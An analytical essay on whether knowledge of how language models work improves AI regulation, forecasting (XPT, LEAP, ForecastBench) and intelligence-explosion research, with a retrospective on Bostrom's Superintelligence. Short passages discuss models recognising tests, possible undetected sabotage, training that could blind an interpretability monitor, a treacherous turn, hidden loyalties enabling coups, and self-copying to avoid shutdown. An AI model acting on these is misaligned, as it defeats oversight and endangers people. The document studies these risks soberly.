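If the method would find a hidden aim 95% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance that the model has one to about 0.6%. Lindsey and colleagues think a clean result from their own method should change someone's mind only very modestly. The regulator can do the calculation at level 2. Estimating the detection rate is much harder, and probably takes a specialist who has tried the method on models with known hidden aims.

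AI governance does not yet depend on evidence about models' internal workings. Sharkey and colleagues found that AI governance frameworks rarely specified how interpretability would be used, and that companies tested and monitored their systems largely without it. The EU and Californian laws on frontier models rely on tests, disclosure and incident reports, and neither requires developers to explain their models' internal computations.

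### The comparison with medicines

Drug regulators have long approved medicines without requiring an explanation of how they work. Since 1962, US law has required companies to show through well-controlled studies that a medicine is effective, but not to identify its mechanism. The US Food and Drug Administration approved lithium for mania in 1970, and scientists still disagree about how it works.

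A controlled trial makes this possible. Researchers might give a drug to 500 randomly chosen patients and a placebo to 500 others. If 60% of the first group improve and 45% of the second, the drug is very probably responsible for the difference, because chance decided who got it. An official who reviews the trial needs to know whether it was fair and whether the patients resemble those who will take the drug. Someone who reviews tests of a language model needs the equivalent knowledge, which is level 2.

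The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a model may recognise that it is being tested, which a lithium tablet can't do. Patients can tell that they are in a trial, so trials use placebos and keep patients from knowing which treatment they are getting. Evaluators can make their tests more realistic, but they have no equally reliable way to keep a model from recognising a test.

Medicines also change less than models after testing. A lithium tablet sold next year will contain the same compound as the one in the trial, but a developer can change a model's weights, instructions or tools after testing it. Customers can build the model into systems that the evaluators never saw, and if the weights are public, anyone can fine-tune it. Regulators could in principle require new tests after every important change, but they would have to decide which changes are important.

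Researchers can study some questions about AI with controlled trials. For example, they could randomly give some students an AI tutor and compare their exam results with other students'. A trial can't easily show whether a model would sabotage its developer if it could do so undetected, because nobody can safely give it many real chances and count how often it does.

Drug trials miss rare harms too. If a side effect affects 1 in 10,000 patients, a trial with 3,000 people has about a 74% chance of finding no cases. Regulators accept this partly because doctors can report side effects later, and the manufacturer can withdraw the drug. Monitoring after release can work similarly for many of the harms chatbots cause. It is much less reassuring if a single failure could be catastrophic, or if the developer can't recall the model.

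Understanding how a language model works internally could help people predict its behaviour in situations that nobody has tested. Knowing a drug's mechanism is valuable in the same way, even when the law doesn't require it. Grapefruit juice, for example, raises the amount of simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, in the blood by blocking an enzyme that breaks it down. Because doctors know this, they can expect other drugs that block the same enzyme to cause trouble too, without waiting for a trial of every combination.

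But even when a mechanism is plausible, researchers still need to measure the outcome. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because those heartbeats predicted death. A controlled trial of two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, found that they increased deaths even though they suppressed the irregular heartbeats. Of the 755 patients who took either drug, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

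AI developers could make a similar mistake. If a company trained a model until "fake" no longer appeared in the lens during tests, the model might have stopped recognising tests, or it might still recognise them through activity that the lens doesn't detect. In the second case, the company would have lost its warning.

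## Do people who know the technology forecast it better?

Nobody can yet predict the next model's abilities from the current model's internal computations, so forecasters rely on past results and judgement. Studies of AI forecasting usually compare domain experts, chosen for their knowledge of the subject, with superforecasters, chosen for their record of accurate forecasts on any subject. If technical knowledge helps people predict AI, the domain experts should do better.

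### Predictions before 2022

The oldest evidence concerns timelines, which are predictions of when AI will match human abilities. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala compared timelines published over several decades. They could not tell the experts' predictions from the non-experts'. Both groups most often expected human-level AI 15 to 25 years from when they were writing. Most of the predicted dates had not yet arrived, so the comparison could not show which group was more accurate.

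Larger surveys have not made expert timelines look much more dependable, and technical skill evidently doesn't give people stable views on when AI will outperform humans. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) review forecasting methods for RAND, a policy research organisation, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. In the latest large survey of AI researchers they cite, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey from the year before. The same researchers' median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, and the time employers would need to adopt the machines doesn't easily explain the 69-year gap. Rewording a question without changing the definition can also move the answers by ten to fifteen years.

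Forecasts of benchmark scores are more informative because researchers can check them within a year or two. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, had forecasters at the company Hypermind predict the best scores on several benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems on which the best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters' central prediction for June 2022 was about 13%, but the actual score was about 50%.

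The contest also asked for predictions for June of 2023, 2024 and 2025. Sarma and colleagues report that, in the results up to 2023, Steinhardt and the users of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, were the best calibrated, meaning their stated probabilities best matched how often things happened. Hypermind's superforecasters were furthest off. Language models drafted most of the RAND report, and its human authors checked and revised it. Steinhardt's result fits the idea that technical knowledge helps, but he is one person. Metaculus doesn't require its users to know any machine learning, although its AI questions probably attract people who follow the field.

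### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A much larger comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), ran from June to October 2022 and ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The superforecasters had earned that name in earlier tournaments by accurately predicting things like foreign elections and the price of gold over a year or two.

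In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, explained how it found the experts. Organisers contacted people in universities, industry and think tanks who had worked on AI, biological risks, nuclear risks or climate change, and asked them to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied, and research assistants judged which applicants were experts in which fields. The organisers accepted more AI experts than climate experts because there were more questions about AI. There were only about ten nuclear experts.

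Karger calls the participants "a convenience sample" because they were people willing to spend four months on forecasts. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People in that movement had been discussing rapid AI progress for years, so the tournament's AI experts may have followed the subject more closely, and worried about it more, than a typical machine-learning professor.

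The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their answers. In the third stage the organisers merged the two kinds of team, and in the fourth each team saw the other teams' predictions. Participants had to explain their reasoning throughout.

They also had money at stake. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the tournament's results, describes prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. The organisers calculated these with a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they really believe. The best-known example is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question it is

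(p − x)²

where p is the forecast probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely and reports 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If the same person exaggerates and reports 90%, the expected score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. These questions covered nuclear weapons, bioweapons, climate technology and AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts forecasting in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant.

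Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat the simple methods of predicting no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median forecasts were perhaps slightly better than predicting no change, but still no better than extending the trend.

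The simple methods had an advantage because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. A method that always predicts continuity does well on such questions but badly when something changes abruptly.

### The AI questions

The experts did better on the questions about AI. The institute reports each group's forecasts for four outcomes that occurred. Three were scores on the benchmarks MATH, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

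| Actual outcome | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

The ratios in the last column measure how strongly each outcome favours the experts. If the four questions were independent, we could multiply them:

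2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

Someone who began with no opinion about whether the experts or the superforecasters understood AI progress better would now favour the experts by about 65 to 1. Someone who began by favouring the superforecasters by 10 to 1 would now favour the experts by about 6.5 to 1.

However, the four questions are far from independent, because they all depended on how quickly language models improved. A person who was too pessimistic about one was likely to be too pessimistic about the rest. If the four results contain only as much information as two independent questions of average strength, the odds fall to the square root of 65, or about 8 to 1. If they amount to a single question, the odds are about 2.8 to 1. The true figure is somewhere in between, and it can't be determined from the tournament because AI progress between 2022 and 2025 happened only once. The 38 questions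 also included other indicators of AI progress, so these four are not the experts' whole record on the subject.

The experts forecast better than the superforecasters but also underestimated progress. On average, they gave the four outcomes a probability of 24.6%, compared with the superforecasters' 9.7%. A government that had planned around the experts' central expectations would have been unprepared for what models could do by 2025.

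The results for climate technology suggest another explanation for the experts' lead, which is that they may expect faster progress in general. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

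Experts may tend to expect fast progress in whatever they work on, partly because they choose fields they think are promising and partly because they hear about successes in their field first. Such a tendency would have made their forecasts more accurate in AI between 2022 and 2025 but less accurate in climate technology. Two fields are too few to establish that experts have this tendency, but the possibility weakens the case that AI experts forecast better because they understood the models.

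### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025, the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a broader group that it plans to survey about AI every month until 2028. The panel's first members included 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists, 119 people who work on AI policy, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

Computer scientists and economists hardly disagreed in the first three surveys, which suggests that knowing how models work does not strongly affect people's forecasts. The institute compared the four kinds of expert in pairs on each question and found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20. Industry staff were not noticeably more optimistic than economists, although a quarter of the industry staff worked at five leading AI companies.

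These comparisons might miss modest differences, because the groups are small and people within each group disagree widely. For example, the most optimistic quarter of experts gave at least an 81% chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous unsolved problems in mathematics, while the most pessimistic quarter gave 30% or less. Economists who join a panel on AI also probably know more about it than most economists. The public, which presumably follows AI less closely than any of the expert groups, predicted less progress than the experts on 71% of questions. The median expert thought that generative AI would assist with 18% of US working hours in 2030, while the public's median was 10%. And 23% of the experts, but 6% of the public, predicted that by the end of 2030 models would saturate FrontierMath, a collection of very hard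 mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch.

Computer scientists and economists can agree and both be wrong. In late 2025, LEAP asked for forecasts of the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the median expert's forecasts as 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the forecast for 2030.

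However, the test had only 15 hard problems, as a reader pointed out below the institute's post. When the institute asked the question, the best models had each solved one; GPT-5.2 solved five, or 33%. The experts' forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, so they were wrong by three. The standard error of a score of 5 out of 15 is about 12 percentage points. The experts did underestimate progress, but the difference between 14% and 33% is less impressive on such a small test.

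Chief executives of AI companies have predicted faster progress than LEAP's median expert. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Executives see unreleased models and know how much computing their companies have ordered, which could improve their forecasts. They also raise money from investors who want to hear about rapid progress. An outsider cannot easily tell how much of an executive's confidence comes from inside knowledge and how much from the need to raise money.

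People can also misread what a panel has predicted. The institute first reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to a scenario of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But LEAP had asked what share of panellists would eventually say that this scenario best matched reality. A panellist who expects the share to be 30% gives that answer whether they are 51% or 99% sure of it, so the answers are not probabilities of the scenario. Readers noticed the mistake, and the institute corrected its wording. Spotting it takes research literacy (level 2), but knowledge of language models doesn't help.

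### Mechanisms or recent trends?

The AI experts in the XPT probably knew more than the superforecasters about how models work and about recent results. Either kind of knowledge could explain their better forecasts on the four AI questions.

Familiarity with recent results would have helped a lot with MATH. Google published the score of about 50% in June 2022, just as the tournament was starting, and the best score 15 months earlier had been 7%. Forecasters who knew this had good reason to expect a very high score by 2024, even if they didn't know how the models worked, while those who had last looked at the benchmark in 2021 would have thought it nearly impossible for language models.

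Forecasts of spending on the largest training runs also suggest that many participants didn't know the trends. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares these forecasts with Epoch's estimates. Some of the experts in this comparison worked on risks other than AI.

| | Epoch | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current spending on the largest run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
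| Growth in spending per year | 34% to 91.4% | 6.4% to 11% | 5.7% to 19.5% |
| Years for spending to double | 1.1 to 2.4 | 6.6 to 11 | 3.9 to 12.5 |

The last row follows from the growth rates. The experts agreed with Epoch about how much the largest run cost, but they expected spending to grow far more slowly than Epoch did. The superforecasters gave lower figures than Epoch for both. Epoch's figures are also estimates, but someone who had plotted the cost of earlier training runs would have struggled to justify a doubling time of six years or more. Both groups also expected algorithms to improve more slowly than Epoch estimated, though the experts were a little closer to Epoch's estimate.

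Some of the superforecasters' doubts were about what models could ever do. One participant recalled that many of the others saw recent progress as the kind of hype that had led to disappointment before, and that he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. When another superforecaster thought it was a great mystery how an AI could understand causality, he pointed them to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on the subject, which made the problem seem more solvable. Conceptual understanding (level 1) can correct a forecast by removing a mistaken reason to think that progress must stop.

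Knowledge of methods could be more valuable when a trend is about to change. By 2022, researchers had found that models solve more mathematics problems when they write out intermediate steps. Someone who knew this, and knew that a program can check mathematical answers, might have guessed that reinforcement learning would work especially well in mathematics. That reasoning leads towards the reasoning models of 2024 and the Olympiad result of 2025. It requires roughly level 2 understanding, because the ideas were in published papers. But the tournament's experts could have read those papers, and they gave a gold medal a probability of only 8.6%.

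None of these studies measured what participants knew about language models, so they can't separate the effects of the two kinds of knowledge. An experiment could do so by randomly dividing several hundred forecasters into three groups. One would get a day's training on how developers make and run models, another would get charts of benchmark scores, spending and compute over the past five years, and the third would get neither. All three would then answer the same questions. The researchers would need many questions that didn't all depend on the same trend, because adding forecasters wouldn't fix the problem of correlated answers.

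Until someone runs such an experiment, the best guess is that knowing recent trends helps more than technical knowledge on most short-run questions. Someone preparing to forecast AI would probably gain more from a week studying past scores, scoring rules and the causes of earlier surprises than from a week learning to train a small model. Understanding a model's internal computations (level 4) currently has no obvious use in forecasting. Even the researchers who study these computations do not claim they can use them to predict the next model's test scores.

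### Language models as forecasters

Language models can now make forecasts, and some people claim they do it as well as superforecasters. If that is true, human forecasters have less need to know every recent result, because a model can collect and weigh the results for them.

The usual evidence is ForecastBench, which Karger, Bastani and colleagues created to test machine-learning systems on a standard set of forecasting questions. The questions have no known answers when the systems make their forecasts, so a model can't have memorised them in training. In the original study, expert human forecasters clearly beat the best language model. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) used questions from two quarters of a Metaculus tournament. The best models seemed to beat the average of the human crowd but did significantly worse than a group of forecasters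 with good records.

Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) disputes commentators' claim that AI had caught up with superforecasters. The claim followed ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, on which four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters' median. By April, after more questions had resolved, only one of the four still was. Good Judgment argues that a lead that disappears within weeks is noise from a small sample.

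The company also compares Brier scores on questions drawn from prediction markets. Superforecasters scored about 0.039 and the best AI about 0.059, so the AI's error was about 50% larger. The difference is real but small. A forecaster who gave 80% probability to every outcome that occurred would score 0.040, and one who gave 76% would score 0.058. For many purposes, a client might accept that difference in return for a forecast that costs almost nothing.

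Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome. But its objection about the small sample is correct, and readers can check it against the leaderboard. Its figures are from April 2026, and several stronger models have come out since.

Even if models consistently matched human forecasters on ForecastBench, that would not show whether they can forecast AI. Most of the benchmark's questions are about other subjects, such as economic data, conflicts and the weather. Many of these questions have long histories that a model can use to calculate how often an event normally happens, but a question about what a new training method will achieve does not. The XPT's superforecasters were very good at questions with long histories and still gave the Olympiad result a probability of 2.3%.

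### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

People who work on long-term futures might hope to use these results to decide whom to believe about the larger risks. In the XPT, AI experts gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period, the experts gave 12% and the superforecasters about 2%. If the best short-run forecasters of AI also agreed about extinction, that would be a reason to take their view more seriously.

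The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into quarters by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' views on long-run risks. Accurate forecasters were about as likely to be worried as inaccurate ones. The correlations between accuracy and these views were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change the minds of either side, even though the organisers rewarded good arguments. A possible explanation is that the participants hardly engaged with each other, and some complained afterwards about teammates who made little effort.

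The institute therefore ran a smaller project with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the concerned group initially put the risk by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptics put it at about 0.1%. The concerned participants were all domain experts, and the sceptics were mostly superforecasters. The participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and, in Karger's view, came to understand each other's arguments well, but the two groups' estimates barely converged.

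The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The best one they found would close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap, on average. One candidate was an independent evaluator such as METR concluding that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. If that happened, the sceptics would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. But they thought there was only about a 1% chance that it would happen, so they expected the question to raise their estimate by about

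0.01 × (1% − 0.1%) = 0.009 percentage points

The two groups mostly agreed about how capable AI would become. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant domains, and the concerned group gave 88%. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI, including human extinction, over the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. They differed mostly about how soon AI would become dangerous, and perhaps about how well societies cope with threats in general. In the XPT, people who thought AI was dangerous also tended to think the same of nuclear weapons and engineered diseases.

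The probability that AI causes human extinction depends partly on what models can do, and partly on whether governments would notice a threat, whether rival states would cooperate, and how hard it is to kill people in remote places. Machine-learning researchers have no special authority on the last three, and superforecasters may know more about some of them. But superforecasters' record comes from questions that resolved within a year or two and usually had precedents, while human extinction has no precedent.

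Estimates of extinction risk also depend on how the question is asked. The institute got a median answer of 5% when it asked members of the public for a percentage, and 1 in 15 million when it asked for odds and gave examples of rare events. Experts and superforecasters are probably less sensitive to wording, but nobody has shown how much less.

The next XPT questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 0.99 to 0.91, or about 1.09 to 1. Either way, people could still reasonably disagree about the risk of extinction.

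## Does research on the long-term future depend on how today's models work?

Long-term futures researchers rarely study language models directly. They mostly ask what would follow if AI could do certain things. But their arguments include technical claims about AI, and some of these claims depend much more than others on how today's models work.

### Technical premises in four arguments

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, Forethought, 2025) argues that once AI can do all the work of AI researchers, progress could keep getting faster even if nobody built another chip. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025) argues that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power because it would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers and officials. William MacAskill's *Better Futures* essays (2025) argue for working to make the future good as well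 as to prevent extinction. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) considers how people should live alongside AI systems with their own interests.

| Argument | Main technical premises | What changes if they are false |
|---|---|---|
| Software explosion | AI can do all of AI research; software improves faster than further improvements become harder to find | Progress speeds up for a while, then slows |
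| AI-enabled coups | AI can replace most soldiers and officials; developers can give it a hidden loyalty that tests miss | Plotters still need many people's help, or inspectors catch them first |
| Better futures | AI can carry out the same instructions faithfully for a very long time | Later generations can undo early mistakes more easily, but survival alone is still not enough |
| Digital minds | Software can have experiences or interests; copying it is cheap | Without interests, people owe it nothing; without cheap copying, digital minds are too few to swamp elections or welfare systems |

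The premise about hidden loyalties is the most closely tied to current models. Researchers can test it with experiments like the one described earlier, in which teams searched for a model's hidden aim. Assessing the premise in *Better Futures* requires much less knowledge of LLMs, since any digital system can store exact copies of its instructions and check them for errors. Whether software can have experiences is largely a philosophical question. However, some theories of consciousness require a particular kind of information processing, so applying one of them to a model requires finding out whether the model processes information that way.

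### What a doubling of research buys

The software-explosion argument depends heavily on one number, usually written r. Eth and Davidson start from the point when AI can replace any remote researcher at a leading AI company. They expect the company could soon run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human researchers, so progress would be much faster than today.

Whether it would keep accelerating depends on which of two effects is stronger. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first, so each further improvement takes more work. The return to research, r, measures the balance between these effects. Doubling the total research done so far multiplies software efficiency (what a fixed amount of computing can achieve) by 2ʳ.

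When r is 1, doubling research doubles efficiency. The company can then run twice as many AI researchers, which is just enough for efficiency to double again in the same amount of time. Each doubling takes less time than the last when r is above 1, and more time when r is below 1.

For example, suppose that the first doubling of efficiency takes two months and that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. Each doubling then takes 2^((1 − r)/r) times as long as the one before.

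| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 9 years |
| 1 | The same | 20 months |
| 1.3 | 15% shorter | 11 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. At an r of 1.3, the formula also predicts infinitely many doublings within 14 months, so it must fail at some point. But even a temporary explosion could end before a legislature passed a law.

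### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input. Both are hard to measure. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) first used the number of published papers as a measure of research input. Its central estimates of r were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but the uncertainties were very large. Counting papers in one field also misses ideas from others. For example, the transformer uses "residual connections", an idea inspired by work on computer vision.

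Their second method used OpenAI's staff and spending on compute. Their figures imply that the company's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while language models' training efficiency tripled. Converted to continuous growth rates, with compute making up two-thirds of research input, this gives

r = 1.1 / (⅔ × 1.3 + ⅓ × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

Other estimates of efficiency growth lead to very different results. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several, which make up most of the table below. The figure of 4 comes from Eth and Davidson's estimate that efficiency doubles every six months, and the figure of 6.3 from a doubling time of 4.5 months in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). The last column divides each growth rate by the same research input as above, so the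 comparison is only rough.

| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5× | 0.35 |
| Pretraining, frontier models | 2.5× | 0.80 |
| Pretraining | 3× | 0.96 |
| All of training | 3.5× | 1.09 |
| Training and running models | 4× | 1.21 |
| Training, software improvements only | 6.3× | 1.61 |
| All of training, a newer estimate | 10× | 2.00 |

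Choosing between these rows requires knowing something about LLMs, for instance that the pretraining figures leave out the gains from post-training.

Computing power may matter more than the choice of row. AI systems could replace a company's researchers, but not the chips on which it runs experiments. If compute makes up two-thirds of research input and stays fixed, doubling the number of researchers multiplies total input by only 2^(1/3), a 26% increase. Ho and Whitfill cut their estimates of r to a third on this assumption, and the same cut would put r below 1 in every row of the table. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have reduced the computing power experiments need in the past, so a company could run more and more of them on the same chips.

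Counting AI researchers also ignores what each one can do. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Tadepalli, a researcher at GovAI, points out that no number of first-year computer science students could plausibly match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do. In this model, if AI could do half the tasks, even an unlimited number of AI researchers would raise research output only about sixfold, because people would still have to do the rest. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the limit would be about 370-fold.

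An explosion then requires returns above 1 for both efficiency and capability. Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability but only 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% interval for efficiency from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurred in 49% of all simulations, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The 49% could be too high because the model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments.

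Cunningham and colleagues study how much AI now speeds up research. By their rough calculation, progress would sustain its own acceleration if a one-point gain on Epoch's index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports from AI engineers suggest that the gain has been about 9% since coding agents came out, but it seems to be rising. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

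### Who can judge these estimates

Much of this work is economics. The formula behind r comes from Charles Jones's 1995 model of economic growth, and the paper by Cunningham and colleagues has nine authors, all economists. Economists can find important mistakes without knowing how a transformer works. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this doesn't follow if new ideas become hard enough to find. An economist might also object, as Ho and Whitfill do, that Jones was describing economies whose inputs grow by a few percent a year, and that his model may fail when the number of researchers grows by orders of magnitude.

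Assessing other parts of the argument requires someone who trains models. The example with ten doublings assumed that twice as many AI researchers would do twice as much research. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that adding more agents and compute to a problem leads to more loss and repetition, and predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential. People who use many agents at once can see how often the agents duplicate each other's work. They can also judge whether a trick that works on a small model is likely to work on a large one, which affects how much a company could learn from small experiments.

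Ho and Whitfill want researchers to test this directly, for example by giving people randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they discover. That would take hands-on skill (level 3), and experiments at the largest scale would need a frontier company's chips. One commenter on their proposal preferred to study what stops AI from doing particular research tasks, such as its difficulty learning continuously on the job. Expertise can't supply some of the missing information. For example, Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much AI companies spend on running models for their own research.

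None of these estimates uses evidence about a model's internal computations, so mechanistic understanding (level 4) adds little for now. A macrostrategist needs research literacy (level 2) and some growth economics to use an estimate of r, and the economics may take longer to learn.

The effort is worthwhile if other conclusions depend on r. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) argues that a software explosion would probably concentrate power in one company or country. If AI also had to design and manufacture better chips, the gains would spread across many countries and industries. Someone who is convinced that r is well below 1 should therefore worry less about a single company suddenly overtaking everyone else, though the slower kinds of explosion could still happen.

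### The argument for ignoring the details of LLMs

Some researchers keep technical detail out of their arguments. Salamon (2011) wrote that the case for an intelligence explosion did not depend on when particular technologies would exist, or on whether computer chips would keep improving at their usual rate. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) declined to tell detailed stories about the future because a story with many steps is improbable even if each step is likely. For example, if ten independent steps each have a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 35%.

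An argument that relies on the details of LLMs contains more of these steps. The AI systems that matter most may not be LLMs, or may differ from today's LLMs as much as today's LLMs differ from the image classifiers of 2012. Someone who learned how leading models worked in 2020 would have had to revise a lot of it once developers started training reasoning models with reinforcement learning.

Many long-term questions also concern institutions, values and incentives. An international lawyer can make progress on who should own resources in space, and what should happen if two powers claim the same ones, without knowing what software the spacecraft will run. A technical expert has no special authority on whether the future would be better with many different societies or one very good one.

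The argument that long-term research doesn't depend on how today's models work is strongest for questions about the distant future. It is weaker for the first few years after AI automates research, the period Forethought mostly studies. If AI automates research soon, the AI systems doing the research will probably be descendants of current LLMs, which is why Eth and Davidson give the most weight to evidence on LLMs. Someone who expects this automation in 2029 has more reason to learn about LLMs than someone who expects it in 2070.

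### *Superintelligence* as a test

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, three years before researchers at Google introduced the transformer. Bostrom did not know how people would build advanced AI, and he considered several possibilities, including simulating a human brain on a computer. The book therefore shows how well arguments about the long-term future of AI apply after the technology changes.

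Nick Bostrom's account of how fast AI might improve is still useful. He defined a system's rate of improvement as the effort and skill applied to improving it, divided by its "recalcitrance", meaning how hard it is to improve further. The debate about r, the returns to AI research effort, is a more precise version of the same question. His claim that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal has also held up, partly because it wasn't a prediction about a particular technology.

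Bostrom also warned of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI with harmful aims behaves well while it is weak, because its developers would otherwise correct it, and acts on those aims only once nobody can stop it. He had to assume that the AI had aims and understood its situation, but not that it was any particular kind of program. Some models now recognise when evaluators are testing them, which makes the second assumption look more realistic than it did in 2014 but doesn't show that these models have harmful aims.

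Critics think LLMs have undermined Bostrom's account of how hard it is to give an AI human values. In one of his examples, an AI with the goal of making people smile paralyses their faces into permanent grins. Any current chatbot can explain why nobody would want that. The model learned the concept of happiness from text, so its developers did not have to define it in code.

Defenders of Bostrom reply, correctly, that he never assumed the AI would misunderstand its programmers. He wrote that it might know what they had meant and still pursue the goal they had actually given it. Getting a model to act on human values is also still a different problem from getting it to describe them. But the critics have a point too, because developers can now tell a model what they want in ordinary language, which readers in 2014 had little reason to expect.

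Another criticism is that the book often describes AI as pursuing a single final goal. An LLM can play a helpful assistant in one conversation and a murderer in the next, depending on the prompt. It is therefore less clear that an LLM would seek resources or resist being switched off, as Bostrom expected of systems with almost any final goal. Training models to complete long tasks could make them more like the systems he described. A philosopher would have to follow current research to judge whether this is happening.

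Bostrom also thought that AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or even hours, which could give one project a decisive lead. So far, LLMs have improved over several years and largely in public, with several companies at similar levels. This is evidence against a sudden jump by an obscure project. It is weaker evidence about what will happen once AI can do all of AI research, when Eth and Davidson expect progress to accelerate.

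The arguments that have lasted best assumed little about how developers would build AI, which supports the case for keeping technical details out of long-term research. However, some of Bostrom's arguments included assumptions about how AI would work, even though he was trying to keep them general. Many readers probably didn't notice these assumptions until LLMs appeared and didn't fit them.

### Borrowed premises

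A researcher who takes technical premises from other people may not notice when two of those premises conflict. For example, a researcher planning how to govern AI might expect a software explosion after reading Eth and Davidson, but rely on a paper on compute governance for the idea that governments can find dangerous projects by their training compute. If software became a thousand times as efficient, a model that once took 10²⁶ FLOP to train would take about 10²³, far below the thresholds in current laws. Eth and Davidson say that a software explosion would quickly make such measures outdated.

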